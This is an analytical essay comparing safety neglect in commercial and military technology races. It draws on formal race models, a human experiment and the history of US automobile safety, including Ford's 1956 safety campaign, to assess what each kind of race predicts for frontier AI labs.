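# Safety in consumer-market technology races and in military races, and what each predicts for frontier AI labs

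## How to compare safety across different races

A technology race is a contest in which two or more organisations try to be the first to develop or deploy a technology. Companies race for customers and governments race for military advantage, and critics have accused both of neglecting safety. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, take part in both kinds of race because they sell to consumers and businesses while governments treat their work as a matter of national power. If commercial and military races tend to lead to different safety failures, it helps to know which kind better predicts where a frontier lab will neglect safety.

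Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows the overlap. The filing, with which the developer of the Claude models offered its shares to the public, describes a company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing also warns investors about a dispute with the Pentagon. The US Department of War had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court.

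Officials often describe AI as a race between countries, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

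### Market races, state races and mixtures

A market race is a contest between companies to win paying users or investors by being first or better. Trying to be first can conflict with safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) observes that companies seeking a competitive advantage often hurry to offer the first product rather than the safest one.

A state race is a contest between governments for military power or strategic prestige. This is broader than Wallace's strict definition of an arms race, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies to AI. Wallace reserved the term for abnormal growth in defence spending, above 10 percent a year and sometimes as high as 20 or 25 percent, against a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. By that standard, a government can modernise its forces against a particular rival without being in an arms race. The broader definition suits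 questions about safety better, because an official can rush a test for fear of a rival regardless of how fast defence spending is growing.

Many real races mix market and military competition, most often where the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, as AI does. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, grants that AI has military applications but classes it with electricity and telecommunications as a general-purpose technology. The racers' motives are also mixed. Schmid, Lambach and colleagues (2025), in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, found economic and security interests in AI development alongside a desire for status. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that both industry constraints and government policy drive developers in China. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of "race conditions", which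 Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) explains as pressure to outpace rival companies or nations.

When a race is part market and part military, classifying each decision is more useful than classifying the technology. The classification depends on who chose to skip a precaution and what they were afraid of losing. A private contractor that rushes a rocket valve to meet a general's deadline is still acting within a state race. A contractor that rushes the same valve to beat another bidder is harder to classify. It is in a market race because it wants a paying customer, but the only customer is a government.

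In either kind of race, safety neglect means leaving a known or easily discoverable hazard unaddressed because addressing it would slow a competitor down, require money or weaken its position. Accidents that nobody could have foreseen don't count, however terrible. The central case is a firm that releases a model even though it understands internally that serious harm is likely. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that market forces will probably push firms to do this.

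Even a company with no rivals can leave a hazard in place to save money, and will find this easier if somebody else gets hurt. Economists call harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide to take the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of this externality from that of competition. An AI lab that gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed adds has a reason to go too fast, even without considering its rivals.

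### Five measures

Counting bodies is a poor way to compare a car with a submarine. Five measures, taken together, give a fairer picture.

Harm per unit of exposure is the number of deaths, injuries or other losses divided by the amount of use, such as miles driven, doses taken or hours at sea. A 1977 article in the magazine *Regulation*, in the Cato Institute's archive, distinguishes exposure risk, which attaches to a specific activity, from injury risk, which accumulates over a period such as a month or a year. A mildly dangerous product in every home can injure more people in a year than a very dangerous one in a few laboratories. *A Review of the Record* (*Regulation*, 1986) adds that people who do something often may become better at avoiding accidents, so a hang-glider pilot's risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to hours in the air. Harm per unit of exposure can therefore differ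 between new and experienced users of identical equipment.

Fix lag is the time from when someone inside the organisation, such as an engineer or doctor, learns of a hazard to when an effective remedy is in force. Insiders may know years before the public does. An announcement or a promised recall does not count as a remedy, because it does not yet protect people.

The remaining three measures are descriptive. One is whether the harm fell on the people who made the decision, customers who chose the product, workers or soldiers under orders, or bystanders with no say. This shows how much of the harm was an externality. Another is disclosure, meaning whether those who knew of the danger told those at risk, how soon, and whether anyone had to force them. The last is what ended the neglect, which might be a lawsuit, a new law, a public disaster, a safer competitor, a stubborn insider, or the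 end of the race. This may be the most useful of the five measures for anyone who wants to change how AI labs behave.

For example, suppose a company sells 200,000 fuel-burning tent heaters to campers, who run each one for 100 hours a year. An army issues 5,000 similar heaters to its soldiers, who run each one for 400 hours a year. Both models have a valve that sometimes leaks burning fuel.

| Measure | The company's heater | The army's heater |
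|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure (one year) | 40 injuries in 20 million hours, or 2 per million hours | 10 injuries in 2 million hours, or 5 per million hours |
| Fix lag | 30 months, from an engineer's first report to the end of a recall | 8 months, from a mechanic's first report to the last new valve |
| Who bore the harm | 34 buyers and 6 of their children | 10 soldiers under orders |
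| Disclosure | The company told buyers after 20 months, when a newspaper called | The army told its units at once and the public 15 years later |
| What ended the neglect | A lawsuit | A general's order after a depot fire |

By simple count, the company looks four times worse. Per hour of use, the army's heater is two and a half times as dangerous, but the army fixed it in about a quarter of the time the company took. A weighted sum of the five rows would depend mostly on the weights, and it would hide the most interesting fact, that the two organisations failed in different places. The table also doesn't show whether a race contributed to either failure.

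### Limits of comparison

The cases that historians know about are a biased sample. A famous disaster leads to an inquiry, which uncovers internal memos. A programme that neglected safety and got lucky leaves much less evidence, as does one that raced hard and took every precaution. Looking only at disasters can also make racing seem to cause them simply because most programmes have rivals. If 90 of every 100 programmes have a rival, and rivalry has no effect on safety, about 90% of disasters will still happen to programmes in a race. Secrecy biases the sample further, because governments can classify accidents that a company would have had to explain to its customers.

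Soldiers and consumers also accept different risks. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr tried to measure how much accidental death a society tolerates in return for a technology's benefits. He cautions that the influence of authorities or dogma can disturb the public's acceptance of involuntary risks, and considers a war in this light. A soldier who volunteered for the army may not have agreed to the risk of faulty equipment. A sensible comparison would exclude combat losses, compare peacetime military accidents with ordinary product injuries, and compare harm to bystanders in one kind of race with harm to bystanders in the other.

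Regulation is harder to account for, because it differs between the two kinds of race along with the competition. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor varies with the suspected cause and may itself produce the effect. For example, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has never issued safety standards for military vehicles, and its rules exempt any vehicle that a manufacturer builds for the armed forces and sells directly to them under contract. If army trucks turned out to be more dangerous than civilian ones, this exemption might explain the gap, rather than an arms race. Military vehicles are still subject to some safety rules. NHTSA notes that military contracts frequently require vehicles to meet the civilian standards, and the U.S. Army's *MIL-STD-1180B* commits the service to following the intent of those standards as long as this "does not degrade essential military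 characteristics". The safety this commitment provides depends on what the army considers essential.

Comparing only races under similar rules leaves out part of a race's effect on safety if the race itself weakened those rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that US officials and AI firms use the contest with China as a reason to avoid regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's call to outrace China rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Rules can also tighten while a race continues. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on December 4, 2026 that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and that three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. If labs test more carefully in 2027, the reason may be these measures rather than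 any easing of the rivalry.

Finally, a new technology is dangerous even without a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) quotes a 2018 passage in which the analysts Geist and Lohn expect the riskiest time to come immediately after AI enables a new capability, a "break-in period" in which errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. Most machines probably go through something similar. A high accident rate in the early years is therefore weak evidence against the racers, much weaker than evidence that they skipped a precaution they knew about.

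### Evidence that the race was the cause

Political scientists use process tracing to judge causes within a single case. James Mahoney, in an article that the methods website BetterEvaluation summarises, breaks the task into showing that an initial event took place, that the outcome followed, and that the event caused the outcome. The third step is the hard one to show, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the evidence for it into four kinds of test, according to what passing or failing each would prove.

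A hoop test can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm it. The claim that a race caused neglect must pass three such tests. The people in charge must have known of the hazard or been able to discover it easily. A workable precaution must have been available to them. They must also have believed, when they made the decision, that a rival was close enough to matter.

Belief in a rival is enough to make people hurry, even if the rival isn't real. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts how American experts in the late 1950s hurried to build long-range missiles because they were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

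Passing a smoking-gun test confirms the explanation, but failing it only weakens the explanation somewhat. For a race, the smoking gun is a record from the time showing that someone skipped, shortened or postponed a precaution because of a rival. In the heater example, an engineer might ask for six weeks to test the valve, and a manager might reply that they must drop the test because a competitor's heater reaches the shops in October. Minutes in which an army staff rejects a test because an enemy's winter equipment will soon be ready would be equally good evidence. A reply that the test costs too much would instead suggest a wish to save money, which a monopolist could also have.

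Most of the evidence people cite is weaker than this. Collier calls it "straw in the wind" evidence, meaning that it lends an explanation some plausibility but neither confirms it nor rules it out. When Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "A race starts today". The remark shows how Microsoft's leadership viewed the launch, but it doesn't show that the company skipped any particular test. The timing of tests is slightly better evidence. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), developers under pressure from a competitor's breakthrough often cut short their planned safety evaluations. If that is right, testing should shrink soon after rivals make announcements, which an outsider with the dates could check.

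The best evidence would be "doubly decisive", meaning that it would confirm one explanation and rule out the others. For example, an organisation might drop a precaution when a rival appears and restore it when the rival gives up, with the same staff, rules and technology throughout. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this strong.

Even a good memo may not settle how much the race is to blame. Decision-makers can underestimate a danger or enjoy taking risks, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) treats these as separate influences from a player's position in the race. Competing explanations are also not always mutually exclusive, a point Collier adopts from the political scientist Sherry Zaks in a 2019 addendum. In Gan's illustrative model of three AI labs, the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between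 racing labs and labs under a common rule depends on the order in which causes are removed. Removing the contest before the externality closes over 90 percent of the gap, but the contest's share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages over both orders.

A manager explaining a disaster afterwards has reason to blame competitive pressure, so a memo from before the accident is better evidence than testimony from after it. Corporate records may also become available sooner, because lawsuits can force a company to hand over its internal messages within a few years, whereas secrecy rules may keep a weapons programme's files closed for decades. Corporate cases may therefore yield more direct evidence of neglect than military ones, even if both kinds of race cause the same amount of neglect.

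## What race models and an experiment predict for firms and for states

A formal model can easily change one feature of a race while holding the others fixed, which is rarely possible with historical cases, but it has to assume how the racers behave. Most race models predict how safety changes with features such as the number of racers or their hostility toward each other. These features may differ between market races and state races, but the models don't directly predict which kind is safer, because they would fit either companies or governments.

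### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, that reflects its skill and resources. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

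A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a firm regards another firm's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

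Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat if

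(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it. That level is Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4 instead, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If the leader in this second case chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. It would do so because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing would be worth 0.36. With enmity of 0.2 or less, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

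Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they know no team's capability, including their own. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 35% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Dropping a precaution then raises a team's chance of winning only modestly on average. Two teams that know they are close have a strong reason to undercut each other on safety. When enmity is low, however, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

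Risk also falls as µ rises, because capability matters more to winning and a team gains less by dropping precautions. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if capabilities are public or unknown to everyone. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk if µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that dropped precautions.

### Do rival states have higher enmity?

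Enmity depends on the particular pair of rivals, and some pairs of states have very little of it. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might. States can still have more reason for enmity than firms do. A general may see a rival's weapon as a threat to the country's survival, as American scientists did when they feared a German atomic bomb, while an executive who loses a market can find another job.

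Enmity is the loss from a rival's safe victory divided by the loss from a disaster, so it also depends on how bad the disaster would be. A government may lose a lot if a rival wins an arms race, but it could lose far more in a disaster that kills its own citizens, so its enmity may be moderate. A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a rival's victory would bankrupt the company, they lose their whole investment either way, and enmity is close to 1. The people who own and run the company would also suffer the disaster themselves, which lowers their enmity if they take it into account.

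Firms may find it easier than states to reduce enmity by agreement. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the basic model, under which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes. If firms with an enmity of 0.4 pledge half the prize, and regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.25. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The clause works because profits can be divided. Military superiority is much harder to share, although governments could run a joint project.

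Hostile great powers therefore probably have higher enmity than firms in a market that can support several competitors. But firms that expect the winner to take everything may have as much enmity as hostile states.

### Decisive leads and desperate laggards

In the basic model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary this feature in a model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. In their model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

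Decisiveness also affects whether information about rivals helps. States may compete less if they learn that they are far apart in the race, but may drastically cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser has a larger effect on safety relative to the winner. The basic model leaves this out because it counts only the winner's precautions.

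A commercial lead is often less decisive than a military one, since customers can later switch to a better product, while a weapon that could disarm an opponent might settle the contest at once. The prospect of such a weapon also creates a danger with no obvious commercial equivalent. As *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions, a rival state may attack to prevent the development of a technology that threatens to shift the balance of power.

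Stafford and colleagues examine when a state that is behind deploys a technology before learning to use it safely. In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys what it has despite the risk. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can achieve the same performance more safely. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, contrary to the basic model's result.

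Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy the weaker version if they draw level. An improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. At higher enmity, states are already willing to take the risk, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

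This mechanism can also apply to companies. A company that is about to run out of money but has a product that almost works is in much the same position as the capable laggard. The main difference from a state is that a company can be bought or closed, which takes it out of the race.

### When rivals choose to slow down

In the models so far, racers seem rather helpless. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

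A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate β. In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is constant, and two cutoffs determine what happens:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing, meaning that both keep level with the safety threshold.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
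- Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and constant racing does not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Firms therefore show more restraint when the danger is greater, as long as they recognise the danger and would suffer from it themselves. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favour pacing.

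Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which a firm's rival cannot see the model. The firm can use the delay to build up a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

Trust matters as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two firms choose when to stop development permanently, and each suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that would never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Quicker detection can then initially make matters worse, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

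Fudenberg and Koh suggest in both papers that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, governments would have to see into each other's programmes to exercise restraint, and military secrecy is a serious obstacle to that. Companies have to show customers what they sell, but they can keep a stronger model for internal use, so they may have only a small advantage in transparency over militaries at the stage that matters.

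### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan's model quantifies a race between three frontier labs, each of which divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability.

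Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same share of research for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent.

The 69 months are a result of the model, but the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces this choice. To take 69 months, labs would have to cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

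To separate the causes, Gan calculates how much cumulative hazard a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule the answer is r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. For a racing lab it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. The first term is three times r because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The second comes from the contest.

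The contest looks far more important in this calculation, but the two causes reinforce each other. Without the contest, labs would spend 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability research. If they still competed but each took into account all of the hazard from its own research, they would spend 3.1 percent. Both figures are far below 50 percent. The balance between the causes also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the contest's average share of the risk gap falls from 65 to 44 percent, and the shared hazard accounts for the rest.

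Adding labs makes each one race harder. Two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four would spend 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that each new lab brings its own computing power. Gan, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing those resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. Market races look worse than military races in this respect, since an industry can easily contain more serious competitors than there are great powers.

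Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that does not limit how fast labs develop. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the labs would respond by racing harder. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would be 4.1 percent. If only one lab held back, that would achieve about 27 percent of what the common rule would, since its two rivals would slow down only partly.

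These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the model keeps each lab's research share constant, ignores revenue from customers during the race, and leaves out harm to everyone except the labs. It also cannot reproduce the assumed racing behaviour if the whole period lasts less than about 13 months. The more dependable result is that a large prize and a shared hazard together cause much more haste than either does alone.

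### An experiment with 338 people

All of these models assume that racers calculate their interests well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han observed how people behave when asked to act for a company in a simple technological race. They recruited participants online and paired them. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

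In every round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each participant earned 1 unit of experimental currency if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

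Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback that wiped out everything a participant had earned in the race. The risk applied only to participants who won or tied, and it equaled the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent risk.

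Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. In the 10 percent condition, which was added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a barely statistically significant difference.

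The researchers designed exploratory analyses after seeing that their main predictions had failed. In one, participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The association is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in a model that gives each pair its own baseline, so some of it may reflect differences between pairs rather than one player reacting to the other.

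The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a participant who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each person's first choice. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. A simpler explanation than fear is that under the rules losers faced no setback, so anyone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher payment in each round without risking anything.

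Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take fewer risks without one. No participant played a government, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment does give some support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, which would matter in both consumer-market and military races.

Language models are a poor substitute for human players here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded quite differently from one another to their rivals and to their position in the race. Some could recall the rules but not keep track of the game.

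### Features that could separate the two kinds of race

The models make different predictions for firms and states, depending on the feature. The last column of the table is a judgement about typical races, and individual cases may not fit it.

| Feature | Effect on safety | Where it is probably greater |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | More enmity lowers safety, both for Armstrong and colleagues and for Stafford and colleagues | Races between hostile states, though firms in a winner-take-all market may come close |
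| Decisiveness | A more decisive race is usually less safe, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues | State races, if the technology could disarm a rival |
| Number of rivals | More rivals usually lower safety, as in Gan's calibrated cases | Market races |
| Information | Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower safety, but seeing quickly whether they have slowed down generally helps restraint | Market races for released products, with little difference for internal work |
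| Share of harm borne by the decision-maker | A larger share raises safety | State races when the victims are a government's own citizens, and market races when liability makes firms pay |

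## Cars in the United States before and after federal safety rules

Until 1968, American carmakers competed for customers without any federal safety standards. They also faced little legal liability when a car's design made a crash deadlier than necessary. Buyers, passengers and pedestrians bore nearly all the harm. Standards, recalls and tougher liability then arrived within about fifteen years, while the same companies kept competing. This allows a rough comparison of a market race with and without rules.

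### Deaths per mile and total deaths

The longest record is the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table that covers every year from 1900 to 2024. The last row below comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
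| 1900 | 36 | 0.1 | 36.00 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The earliest rates are uncertain. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* says 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated miles driven, so earlier rates must be reconstructions. The council gives a rate of 18.65 for 1923, rather than 21.02.

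Between 1923 and 1966, before there were any federal vehicle standards, the death rate per mile fell by 74 percent. Annual deaths nearly tripled because Americans were driving almost eleven times as far. The rate fell by about 3.1 percent a year in that period, slightly faster than the 2.6 percent a year between 1966 and 2024. The slower decline after 1966 doesn't by itself show that regulation failed, because the rate had stopped falling before Congress acted. It rose by 12 percent between 1961 and 1966, then fell by 41 percent over the next ten years.

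Much of that drop came from factors other than safer cars. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a study for NHTSA, separates the effect of vehicle technology from that of everything else. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles alone, including greater use of seat belts, would have cut it by 56 percent, and everything else alone would have cut it by 57 percent. The two effects multiply, so about 19 percent of the original rate remained (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19).

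"Everything else" includes Interstate highways and guardrails, laws against drunk driving, faster ambulances and better surgery. It also includes changes in who drove and where. The share of young drivers shrank, women drove a larger share of the miles, and people moved from the countryside to metropolitan areas, where a mile of driving is less deadly. Most of this improvement came between 1965 and 1975, as baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years. Vehicle technology had cut the risk by less than 10 percent by 1975, partly because many older cars were still on the road.

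Kahane does not break down the fall in the death rate before 1960. Better roads and more experienced drivers probably explain a lot of it, and carmakers adopted improvements such as four-wheel brakes and safety glass without a federal order. A market race clearly didn't stop driving from becoming safer. But the death rate can fall because roads and drivers improve, even while companies leave out precautions they know about.

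### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

By the end of 1954, carmakers had good evidence about how crashes injured people. Researchers at Cornell University had police and doctors in parts of three states fill out detailed forms on every wreck for sixty days, according to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a study of the years 1949 to 1956 for the US Department of Transportation. The researchers estimated that 20 percent of crash victims were hurt because they flew out of the car, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many motorists believed that being "thrown clear" would save them. Cornell suggested stronger door latches and seat belts.

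Ford and Chrysler gave the Cornell project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of the project's budget. General Motors (GM), which sold about half of the country's new cars, refused to contribute. In 1955 a committee of the industry's trade association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, called seat belts "not essential for safe driving" and argued that engineers could not ethically recommend them before knowing whether they caused injuries. Gandelot said medical research had deeply impressed the committee. In the experiment he meant, researchers had dropped drugged dogs in a cage with window-washers' belts across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's findings, and the association never published them.

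Ford had meanwhile compared 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 similar cars that did not, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division and later became secretary of defense, backed a set of safety features for the 1956 models under the name "Lifeguard". Three of them were standard on every Ford:

- door latches that were less likely to spring open in a crash
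- a steering wheel with its hub six inches below the rim, so that it would collapse slowly under the driver's weight
- a rear-view mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass

Seat belts and padding for the instrument panel and sun visors were optional. Buyers paid $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone. Ford calculated that the full package could reduce crash injuries by 35 to 50 percent. It left the belts optional because five of them would have added about $25 to the cost of each car, or more than $37.5 million over the year, and few motorists knew how to use them.

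Ford's safety advertisements began in September 1955. The company raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. It sent dealers brochures with pictures of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television. Chevrolet, GM's largest brand, had a restyled car, a more powerful engine and a string of stock-car victories, and advertised that "the hot one's even hotter". Ford had barely changed its styling since 1955. GM still responded to the safety campaign, and by late autumn it was offering the seat belts it had earlier refused to provide.

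Chevrolet began pulling ahead of Ford in late December 1955. In late January 1956, Ford's top management told its public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. New advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Ford kept the Lifeguard features on its 1957 cars but added no new ones. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

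### Did safety fail to sell?

Ford's customers bought more safety equipment than the slogan implies. Ronan quotes a November 1956 press release in which Ford compared the two safety options with other options in their first year on sale.

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 14% |
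| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Ronan also gives a lower figure for seat belts, 11.2 percent. Either way, demand exceeded supply. McNamara told a House subcommittee that manufacturers used to supplying about 50 buckles a month suddenly had to supply 1,000 a day, and that dealers ran short. The comparison slightly overstates the demand for safety, because padding was cheap and Ford had spent millions of dollars advertising it. Still, almost half of Ford's customers bought the padding.

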